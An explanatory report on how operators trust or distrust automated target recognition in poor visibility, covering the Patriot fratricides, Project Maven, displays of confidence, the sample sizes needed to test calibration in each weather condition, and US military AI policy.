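During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These were two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged in the campaign.

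The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, cited the poor performance of the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, weak links between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation. Weather was not the cause. Training had taught the crews to trust the software.

The incidents are relevant because the crews relied on the machine's classification when they had little independent evidence and their means of checking it were failing. The Defense Science Board writes that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". An operator looking at a fogged camera image is in a similar position if the recogniser's label is the clearest thing on the screen.

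Hawley traces the failure back many years. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The Army traditionally trained operators through routine drills, and the general who commissioned the review complained of an "absolute trust in automation". The operators largely did what the organisation had taught them, so their individual psychology leaves much of the problem unexplained.

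The incidents also show how rare errors can make up a large share of a system's engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But US units engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Even a recogniser that seldom mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one can produce many dangerous reports if most of the vehicles it encounters are friendly.

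### Approval at speed

A recognition system can produce targets faster than people can check them carefully. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, relates how one officer described agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." With Maven's help, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed 267 potential targets to Ukraine on its busiest day.

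The quotation does not show whether the officer was wrong to accept those results, or what the weather was like. But speed matters more in fog if each image takes longer to check. If one person took 20 seconds to check a clear image, 267 targets would take about an hour and a half. At a full minute per foggy image, they would take nearly four and a half hours. A unit that kept to its clear-weather schedule would have to skip most of the extra checking.

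At the invented error rates in the first table, about 3 of 267 identifications in clear air would be wrong after the check, compared with about 64 in fog. More reviewers would help if time were short, but not if they were all looking at the same unreadable image.

### When people ignore good advice

Operators may also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Forcing the crew to rely more on themselves would not have prevented that error.

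In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received the algorithm's advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). But random advice should have contradicted them in only about half of those rounds, so the count seems to include cases where a cadet already had the right answer and kept it.

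Even after a rough adjustment, the cadets still show considerable aversion to the advice. If half the advice was right, they received correct advice in 258 trials and changed their answers in about 29 of them. At their practice accuracy of 77%, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of those trials. They may therefore have refused about half of the corrections they needed.

Distrust also depends on what the machine is advising about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could understand morality. They might be more willing to believe it about the shape of a vehicle. Some distrust is justified. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia disconnected an early version of Maven because they found it useless. Later, during a raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes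 whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

Operators also make mistakes in fog without a machine. In the example with near and far vehicles, the operator could make out only 47.5% of the vehicles alone, but with the machine's help about 76% of the final identifications were right. Without the machine, the operator would have to guess at more than half of the vehicles or leave them unidentified.

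Leaving a vehicle unidentified may be the safer choice. Suppose an unaided operator in fog fires only at the 10 vehicles in 100 that seem unmistakable, and is wrong about one. If a model gave every vehicle a confident label, the same operator might fire at 50 and be wrong about 12. The error rate among the vehicles fired at would rise from 10% to 24%, and the number of mistaken attacks would rise twelvefold.

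## Does showing the machine's uncertainty help operators?

Showing the machine's uncertainty helped in some experiments and made no overall difference in others. Pilots did better with a display of the system's changing confidence when its low-confidence advice was usually wrong. Students did no better overall when shown the system's confidence in a task where even low-confidence advice was usually right. The evidence comes mostly from simulators and laboratory tasks, a few of them military. None of these experiments tested a working recognition system in real bad weather.

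### Pilots in simulated icing

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice, which can make an aircraft stall. Fifteen pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw its confidence as it changed during the flight.

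The pilots with the changing display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. An operator in fog who knows only a recogniser's average accuracy is in a similar position to the pilots without that display.

However, the confidence levels in this experiment were unusually informative. The system was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). Suppose there were two possible responses, and high and low confidence were equally common. A pilot who always followed the advice would be right 57% of the time, while one who did the opposite whenever confidence was low would be right 82% of the time. Some pilots reported always disagreeing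 with low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right.

This strategy would work less well in target recognition. If a recogniser chooses among ten vehicle types and its low-confidence reports are right 25% of the time, an operator who rejects "tank" still has nine other types to choose from.

### Students with an honest adviser

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a similar test with 131 students. In each of 200 trials, they had up to 25 seconds to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A software adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also displayed "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". These students learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60%, which matched how often the adviser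 was right with each label.

The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, although the students did pay attention to them. When the adviser was only somewhat confident, the students rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, but got no better at telling the two apart.

One possible reason is that both labels were attached to advice that was more likely right than wrong. A student with no other information should have followed the adviser whichever label it displayed. The labels could help only students whose own judgement was better than the adviser's in some cases and worse in others. The table shows this for an operator whose errors are independent of the machine's and who is equally sure of every answer. The machine is right in 60% of low-confidence cases and 90% of high-confidence cases, and each kind makes up half the total.

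| Operator's accuracy alone | Best accuracy without labels | Best accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 85% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

The operator in the top row can hardly see through the fog. The labels do not improve this operator's choice between two answers, because the machine's answer is better than the operator's even when its confidence is low. They could help if the operator could put off the decision. The students could not do that, so the experiment did not test what may be the most valuable use of a low score in bad weather.

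Other results are also mixed. The paper cites two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. They did not use an aid's advice any better when it came with a numerical rating, odds such as 39:1 or a percentage. The paper also cites studies in which alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", led to better results than alarms that were only on or off. People in the alarm studies were also doing a second task, and the paper suggests they may have relied more on the warning level because they had less time to check for themselves. A busy operator watching several screens may therefore benefit more than these students did.

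Showing the adviser's reasoning worked better than showing its confidence. In half the trials, a more detailed display showed which factors the adviser had considered and how it had scored each vehicle. Students decided faster with this display and accepted more of the correct advice, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice. An explanation may therefore make a recogniser more useful without making its errors easier to catch.

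Teaching people when to trust the machine may not solve the problem either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback meant to correct people's trust in an automated adviser did not help them use it more accurately.

### Combat identification

Soldiers already use a simpler aid to avoid shooting their own side. In one type of combat identification system, a unit on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to another person. If that person is a friendly soldier, a unit on their helmet replies. No reply could mean the person is an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose unit is not working.

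To interpret this silence, the soldier needs to know how often the units fail. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are friends. If 95% of friends' units work, about 5% of the people who do not reply are friends. If only 60% work, the figure is about 29%. The display looks the same in both cases, so a soldier who does not know the failure rate cannot tell how cautious to be.

Canadian researchers examined whether people adjust to what they know about a different aid, an automatic target detector. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* quotes Justin Hollands of Defence Research and Development Canada on the results. People detected targets much better with the aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. Those who knew about its bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias.

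Motherboard presents this as a benefit of informing soldiers about the aid, but following a bias is not the same as correcting for it. An operator who knows that a recogniser labels too many trucks as tanks should require more evidence before accepting "tank".

A live-fire experiment in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* came closer to bad-weather conditions. Twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and decided whether to engage friendly or threat targets. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects, but the experiment did not test a display of the aid's uncertainty.

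### What if the displayed number is wrong?

A display can improve an operator's decisions only if the confidence score it shows is accurate in the current weather. In the fog example with automatic gain, a score of 0.9 meant a 59% chance of being right. Showing that score in a larger font or a better chart would make it easier to read, and so more likely to mislead the operator.

Whether showing a wrong confidence figure is worse than showing none depends on what the operator would otherwise assume about the machine's reliability. Suppose that in fog the machine correctly identifies 60% of vehicles and the operator, working alone, correctly identifies 70%. Suppose also that the vehicles are of two equally common types, that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's, and that the operator follows whichever source seems more reliable.

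| What the display shows | What the operator believes about the machine | Whose answer the operator uses | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | It is as good as in clear weather | Machine's | 60% |
| No score | It is unreliable in fog | Operator's own | 70% |
| 0.9 | It is 90% accurate | Machine's | 60% |
| 0.6 | It is 60% accurate | Operator's own | 70% |

The inflated score lowers a sceptical operator's accuracy by ten percentage points but does no further harm to one who already trusts the machine too much. An underconfident score leads the operator to rely on the machine too little. If the machine were right 90% of the time but displayed 0.6, the operator would use their own answers and lose 20 percentage points of accuracy.

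None of the experiments described above compared an accurate confidence score with an inflated one under the same conditions. The labels shown to the students were accurate, and the pilots' low-confidence warnings usually accompanied wrong advice. The experiments therefore do not show directly whether displaying an inflated score is worse than displaying none.

In the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, an unearned claim that the adviser had been extensively tested made cadets more willing to change their answers. This is indirect evidence that an inflated confidence score could also sway operators, but the claim was about the adviser in general, and a score on each report might have a different effect. A direct test would show several groups the same foggy images and machine answers, and give each group either no score, an inflated score, an accurate score or one that was too low.

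### Ways of showing uncertainty

A percentage is compact and precise, but people can misread it. Gardony and colleagues cite research in which counts, such as "8 out of 10", communicated uncertainty better than percentages, especially to people less comfortable with numbers. Much of that evidence comes from studies of health risks and hurricane forecasts. Gardony and colleagues' own experiment with soldiers did not support that finding, because a row of ten dots had no clear advantage over a bar.

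Counts also lose detail. The soldiers' display rounded each estimate to the nearest 10%, so an estimate of 96% filled all ten dots and looked certain. If one in 25 such reports is wrong, an operator who sees 100 of them will see about four errors shown as certain.

Some displays animate uncertainty by showing a series of possible outcomes, each appearing as often as its probability suggests. Gardony and colleagues cite evidence that this helps people judge a range of values better than error bars do. But a review by Australia's defence research agency, DST Group, found that animated displays were generally less effective than static ones for making decisions.

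Reading an animation takes time, which may partly explain the difference. Suppose a display switches between "tank" and "truck" ten times a second, with each image chosen independently and "tank" appearing 70% of the time on average. After one second, the share of "tank" images would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. After 3.3 seconds, the average time the soldiers took to respond, it would still be about 8 points. An operator could read the figure "70%" almost immediately. *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) explains that air defence experts may have a few minutes to identify an object, so an animation might be more practical there.

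Symbols can show uncertainty without adding text. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment in which degraded or blended icons improved performance on a radar identification task. In another study, cited by Gardony and colleagues, people rated fuzziness the most intuitive sign of uncertainty and transparency the least, with lightness of colour in between. These ratings do not show that fuzziness improves decisions, and a fuzzy box could hide part of an already faint target.

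Colour can also mislead in military displays because it often shows whose side an object is on. Red commonly means hostile, so an operator could mistake a red low-confidence warning for an enemy symbol. Colour bands also hide differences within each band. If every confidence score above 0.8 is green, a report at 0.81 looks the same as one at 0.99.

The evidence on written labels is mixed. DST Group reports that adding written confidence to a symbol for uncertainty made people worse at identifying targets, possibly because it gave them too much information. But in *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025), a label showing probabilities worked better than a dot that revealed them when the user hovered over it. The probabilities were for identities reported by an aided target recognition system in a simulated battle on a military map. The simulation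 paused at decision points so that the researchers could assess how well users understood the situation.

Users of the label understood the situation best. The researchers note that these users could read every probability without hovering, so the result may be due more to easier access than to an advantage of text over symbols. The sample was small, and a paused simulation puts less time pressure on users than a real operation does.

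A system can also hide low-confidence detections. This reduces clutter but also removes some correctly found objects, as in the earlier example of a raised operating threshold. The loss can be larger in bad weather if the scores fall too far, as the road detector's did in real fog. Marking these detections faintly instead would keep them available to an operator who has time to check them.

Finally, the display can warn operators when conditions fall outside those in which engineers tested the system. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a British and American military research programme, proposes using evidential learning to alert people when a target classifier can no longer give reliable recommendations. This depends on the network detecting the change, which it may fail to do in fog of a kind absent from its training data.

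Warning operators about the weather requires less of the recogniser than giving them a confidence score. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of uncrewed vehicles in which people saw details of the system's reasoning along with messages about uncertainty, such as fog's uncertain effect on a vehicle's speed. This information sometimes helped them accept more correct advice. For target recognition, an equivalent message might be "visibility 400 m; not tested below 1 km". This doesn't give the probability that a report is right, but it also doesn't imply an accuracy that nobody has measured, as a score of 0.9 does.

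### Workload and ignored warnings

The students who saw confidence labels decided more slowly and reported a higher workload when the adviser was only somewhat confident. The overall comparison did not show this, probably because high-confidence advice was equally common and the students handled it faster. In fog that lasts all day, a well-calibrated recogniser might give low scores to most of its reports, leaving few easy cases to offset the slowdown and extra workload.

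Suppose a recogniser produces 300 reports an hour, and an operator needs an extra 20 seconds to check each low-confidence report. If 10% of reports have low confidence, the checks for an hour's reports take 10 minutes. If fog raises the share to 80%, they take 80 minutes, so the operator would have to skip some checks even if every warning were justified.

The usual objection is that people learn to ignore frequent warnings, which can be reasonable when the monitor is poor. In the earlier example of a monitor for mild image damage, only 8% of flags were correct. An operator who dismissed every flag would be right 92% of the time, but would also dismiss all 475 correct ones. Theories of attention cited in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* predict that people will ignore such warnings, because people look for information where they expect it to be useful.

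Reducing false alarms therefore probably matters more than making warnings louder or brighter. Graded warnings may also help, as they did in the alarm studies, if the levels separate reports that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong. In steady fog, repeating the same warning beside every vehicle adds little. A single message about visibility could stay on the screen, while the marks on individual vehicles show which ones to check first.

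## How is self-assessed reliability tested, and what do military rules require?

Testers check a recognition model's confidence scores against labelled outcomes, separately for each condition in which people will use the model. This takes far more independent images than most tests contain. US policy calls for reliable and robust military AI, but the presidential order on which it now rests does not mention calibrated confidence. The only experiment described below used rescue robots in a training arena and did not test military sensors or bad weather. The rest of the evidence is arithmetic, design guidance and policy documents.

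### Testing each condition separately

The rarer a condition is in a test, the less it affects an expected calibration error (ECE) computed over mixed weather. If 5% of test detections come from foggy images and their confidence scores are 60 percentage points too high, they add at most 0.03 to the pooled ECE. A detector that is otherwise well calibrated would still pass a limit of 0.05.

Testers should report results separately for each condition, but "fog" is too broad a label. Fog with 800 m visibility and fog with 200 m visibility are different test conditions, so testers should record visibility with an instrument. Before the test, they should fix the operating threshold and any recalibration, and they should exclude images used for fitting from the test set. With each result, they should report the number of detections, the direction of the error and the share of targets missed.

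The number of detections required depends on how precise the answer must be. If the true share of right detections in a score band is p, the number needed to estimate it within a margin d at 95% confidence is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For p = 0.9 and a margin of 5 points, n is 138.3, so a tester needs 139 independent detections with scores near 0.9. Lower score bands need more detections, because outcomes vary more when a detector is right about half the time.

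| Share right in the band | Detections needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 139 |
| 0.8 | 246 |
| 0.7 | 323 |
| 0.6 | 369 |
| 0.5 | 385 |

The five bands together need 1,462 detections, so testing them in each of five conditions (clear weather, fog, rain, snow and darkness) takes 7,310. High scores may also be scarce in fog. If only 1 in 20 detections in fog scores near 0.9, a tester has to collect about 2,780 of them to get the 139 needed for that band.

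Even 139 detections give an estimate only to within 5 points. If 118 of them are right, or 85%, the 95% interval runs from 79% to 91%. At a stated confidence of 0.9, the detector could then be almost perfectly calibrated or more than 10 points overconfident. A stricter test would require the whole interval to lie between 85% and 95%. A perfectly calibrated detector would need about 380 detections to have an 80% chance of passing.

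### Why video frames count for less

These numbers assume independent detections. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 139 frames of one truck in under five seconds, and if the detector mistakes the truck for a tank in the first frame, it will probably do so in most of the others. With m frames per clip and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same clip, n frames are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

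independent ones. If each clip has 25 frames and the correlation is 0.8, a clip is worth about 1.2 independent detections. Reaching 139 would take 113 clips, preferably from different days and places, since clips filmed in the same fog bank also resemble each other.

Even weak correlation matters when each image supplies many samples. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested two models for search-and-rescue (SAR) robots. One classified the terrain in small square patches of an image. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.385 on simulated images of a disaster arena and 0.403 on photographs of the real arena.

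When the researchers treated all the patches as independent, the 95% interval for the increase was 0.005 to 0.032, so calibration seemed slightly worse on real images. But the 11,413 real patches came from only 72 photographs. Allowing for this made the interval about three times as wide, from −0.022 to 0.059, so the increase could have been due to chance. The wider interval is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent samples. With roughly 158 patches per photograph, a correlation of only about 0.05 between patches from the same photograph would be enough to cause this.

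### What simulation can replace

Simulation can supply combinations that are hard to film, such as a rare vehicle in snow at night. It also lets testers isolate the effect of fog by changing the visibility while keeping the vehicle, background and camera angle the same. This makes it useful for finding failures and deciding which real conditions to test first. It cannot establish that identifications scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time in real fog, because the simulated fog may leave out whatever causes the errors.

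In the rescue-robot study, two models responded differently to the change from simulated to real images. The second was a version of YOLO that labels pixels. The researchers fitted corrections on simulated images and applied them unchanged to both sets of test images.

| Model | Correction | ECE, simulated images | ECE, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier | None | 0.385 | 0.403 |
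| Terrain classifier | Temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Terrain classifier | Isotonic regression | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| YOLO | None | 0.448 | 0.035 |
| YOLO | Temperature scaling | 0.201 | 0.642 |
| YOLO | Isotonic regression | 0.301 | 0.248 |

Both corrections worked well for the terrain classifier, which was overconfident in both settings, but temperature scaling made YOLO's ECE on real images 18 times as large. In simulation, YOLO was right on 54% of the pixels the researchers scored, so the correction lowered its confidence sharply. On real images it was right on 98.5%, so the lowered confidence was far below its accuracy.

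Temperature scaling more than halved YOLO's ECE on the simulated test images, so the problem was not visible in those results. A small set of labelled real images would have revealed it. Simulation can therefore reduce the amount of real bad-weather testing that target recognition needs, but each condition and each model still needs some.

### Testing calibration together with coverage

YOLO had a low uncorrected ECE of 0.035 on real images, but it labelled only 1.0% of their pixels, down from 6.0% in simulation. The ECE describes only those few pixels, on which the model was very confident. Argüello Ron and colleagues therefore propose that acceptance tests report coverage, the share of the image that the model labels, alongside accuracy and calibration.

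For target recognition, coverage should be measured as the share of known targets that a detector reports at the threshold operators will use, rather than the share of pixels it labels. Most of a surveillance image is background, so a detector that labels 1% of the pixels might have found every vehicle. The rescue-robot figures have a similar weakness, because part of each scene may have contained nothing that YOLO was trained to label.

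The proposal also includes conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one. For the terrain classifier, the standard method returned all five labels every time, so its sets always contained the correct label but were useless because they ruled nothing out. An acceptance test therefore has to record the size of the sets as well as how often they contain the correct label.

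An adaptive version, which adjusts its cut-off according to how often recent sets missed the right label, did better. With a target of 90%, its sets contained the right label 90.7% of the time and averaged 3.5 labels. The researchers suggest passing any case with more than one label to a person or another system. At that average size, at least 63% of the sets must have had more than one label, so most cases would be passed on. The method also needs the right answer soon after each prediction. A test team can supply it, but an operator watching a distant vehicle in fog may never find out what it was.

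The study covers one arena, with 52 simulated and 72 real test images, so its figures may not apply elsewhere. Its argument for reporting coverage depends less on the sample, because ECE leaves out missed objects in any setting.

### Starting from the decision

Most acceptance tests would still not specify how accurate a score needs to be. Canal and colleagues, whose work the US Defense Department funded, base that requirement on the decision the score will inform. An engineer first lists the methods that suit the task. If the model is already trained, only methods that adjust its output remain. The engineer then picks a form of uncertainty that the user, a person or another program, can interpret, and compares published results for the remaining methods. Next, the engineer assigns a penalty to each combination of action and true situation. Finally, the engineer tunes the method to reduce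 the average penalty and judges it by that average, not by ECE.

One of their examples is a drone that looks for enemy vehicles and must choose between following a vehicle and continuing to scan the area. The costs are illustrative:

| Vehicle | Cost of following | Cost of continuing to scan |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly military | 50 | 0 |
| Enemy military | 0 | 100 |
| Civilian | 75 | 0 |

If the scores for friendly, enemy and civilian are f, e and c, following has the lower expected cost when

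$$50f + 75c < 100e$$

Suppose a vehicle in fog gets scores of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. The expected loss is 35 for following it and 45 for scanning, so the drone follows. If the true chances for such vehicles are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the enemy score of 0.45 was 15 points too high. The expected loss is then 45 for following and 30 for scanning, so the drone should have kept scanning.

The break-even enemy score ranges from 0.33 if the only alternative is a friendly vehicle to 0.43 if it is a civilian one. This drone would make the same choice at 0.7 as at 0.9, so scores near 0.9 are the wrong ones to test. Testers would need about 369 independent detections with enemy scores near 0.4 in each condition. The cut-off for a decision to fire would be much higher. If a wrongful attack counts as 19 times as bad as a missed one, the break-even score is 0.95, and estimating accuracy there to within 2 points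 takes about 457 detections.

The method has not been tested in the field. The drone example assumes that the detector locates vehicles perfectly and that exactly one vehicle is in view, which leaves out targets that fog hides. Canal and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may not know the real costs or how a user will respond to a score, and may have too few labelled images for tuning. One recogniser may also serve several users who make different decisions, so a score tuned for choosing a drone's flight path could mislead an officer choosing targets.

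Their method can also conflict with calibration. They point out that people sometimes make better decisions with scores that are deliberately miscalibrated to allow for human psychology. If operators habitually discount a warning, for example, exaggerating it might produce the right response. But this relies on a good model of how operators behave, and a model fitted in clear weather may be wrong for people who can barely see the target.

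### Military research on self-assessment

Engineers at Sandia had proposed characterising recognisers before use. Other US military research has sought ways for networks to estimate their own limits. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme to develop systems that can assess how well they will perform a task and explain this to a human partner. Such an assessment would cover the task and the conditions as well as the individual detection.

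The Army Research Laboratory's *AI research strengthens certainty in battlefield decision-making* (2021) describes related work with several universities. The researchers sorted the sources of uncertainty in military information networks and designed a workflow for managing them. They wanted a network's high-confidence outputs to be correct, and aided target recognition was one of the intended uses. The announcement gives no accuracy or calibration figures and doesn't mention any unit using the result.

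The project does add conditions worth testing, because it considered battlefields where platforms are destroyed, communication links fail and an enemy feeds false data to sensors. A recogniser that combines a thermal camera with radar might be well calibrated in fog while both sensors work, but overconfident once the radar link drops. Testing each fault in each kind of weather multiplies the number of conditions, and therefore the number of detections needed.

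### What US rules ask for

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original 2012 version. It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, and its guidelines are meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. It calls for realistic testing and for controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand. But it has no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026. Under these requirements, a system could be tested in fog and display a confidence score without anyone checking whether the score was accurate.

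On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. Whether the Pentagon has issued the new version is unconfirmed. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), indicates what the update must be consistent with.

The order calls for AI that is reliable and robust. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness means maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The definition of robustness is therefore relevant when a recogniser intended for clear air is used in fog. The order does not specify which measure of performance counts, so a developer could report accuracy alone.

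The order addresses operators' understanding by requiring a training curriculum that covers the limitations of current AI. It also gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI, and includes plans for a test range for national security uses. A calibration test would fit naturally among these methods, but the order does not mention calibration or confidence scores.

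A recogniser that only advises people may receive less scrutiny than a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the new directive adopted this view, an aided recognition system that feeds such software could face the same reviews as a missile.

People may also check fewer of a recogniser's reports in future. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an NDTV article carrying a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished US targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine envisages a shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If people moved to monitoring, a recogniser's own score would often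 determine which cases they checked, so they would be less likely to see errors it made with high confidence.

### Should the rules require calibration?

The argument for requiring calibration specifically is that a system could meet a general requirement to be "reliable" by passing an accuracy test. Two recognisers that are both right on 70% of foggy images would get the same result on that test, even if one had an average confidence score of 0.70 and the other 0.92. Testing calibration takes little extra work once a tester has labelled the images, because both tests use the same detections.

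The main objection to a numerical limit is that developers could meet it without making the scores more useful. They can get a low ECE by keeping thousands of boxes with near-zero scores, discarding every difficult detection or giving every report the same score. Preventing this would require rules on the score cut-off, missed targets and error detection, and the right choices vary between systems. According to Canal and colleagues' work, a limit on average calibration may also be too strict for scores that never affect a decision and too lenient near the break-even point.

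Testing also takes time, and commanders may need a system before there is enough test footage from snow. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order on counter-drone systems that requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of use. The order also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If the Pentagon applied this rule to target recognition, a move from desert to snow would have to count as a material change for a new review to be allowed.

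A requirement to report calibration for each condition, along with the number of independent detections and the share of targets missed, would avoid most problems of a single pass mark. This requirement seems more practical in national rules, such as Directive 3000.09 or Britain's JSP 936 on military AI, than in an agreement from the UN talks on autonomous weapons, because outsiders could not check the figures without test data that armed forces rarely share.

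Such a requirement need not delay every system until testing is complete. The counter-drone order allows interim and conditional approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. A recogniser could likewise be approved for visibility above 1 km. In thicker fog, it would display "not tested" instead of a score until testers had collected enough independent detections in those conditions.
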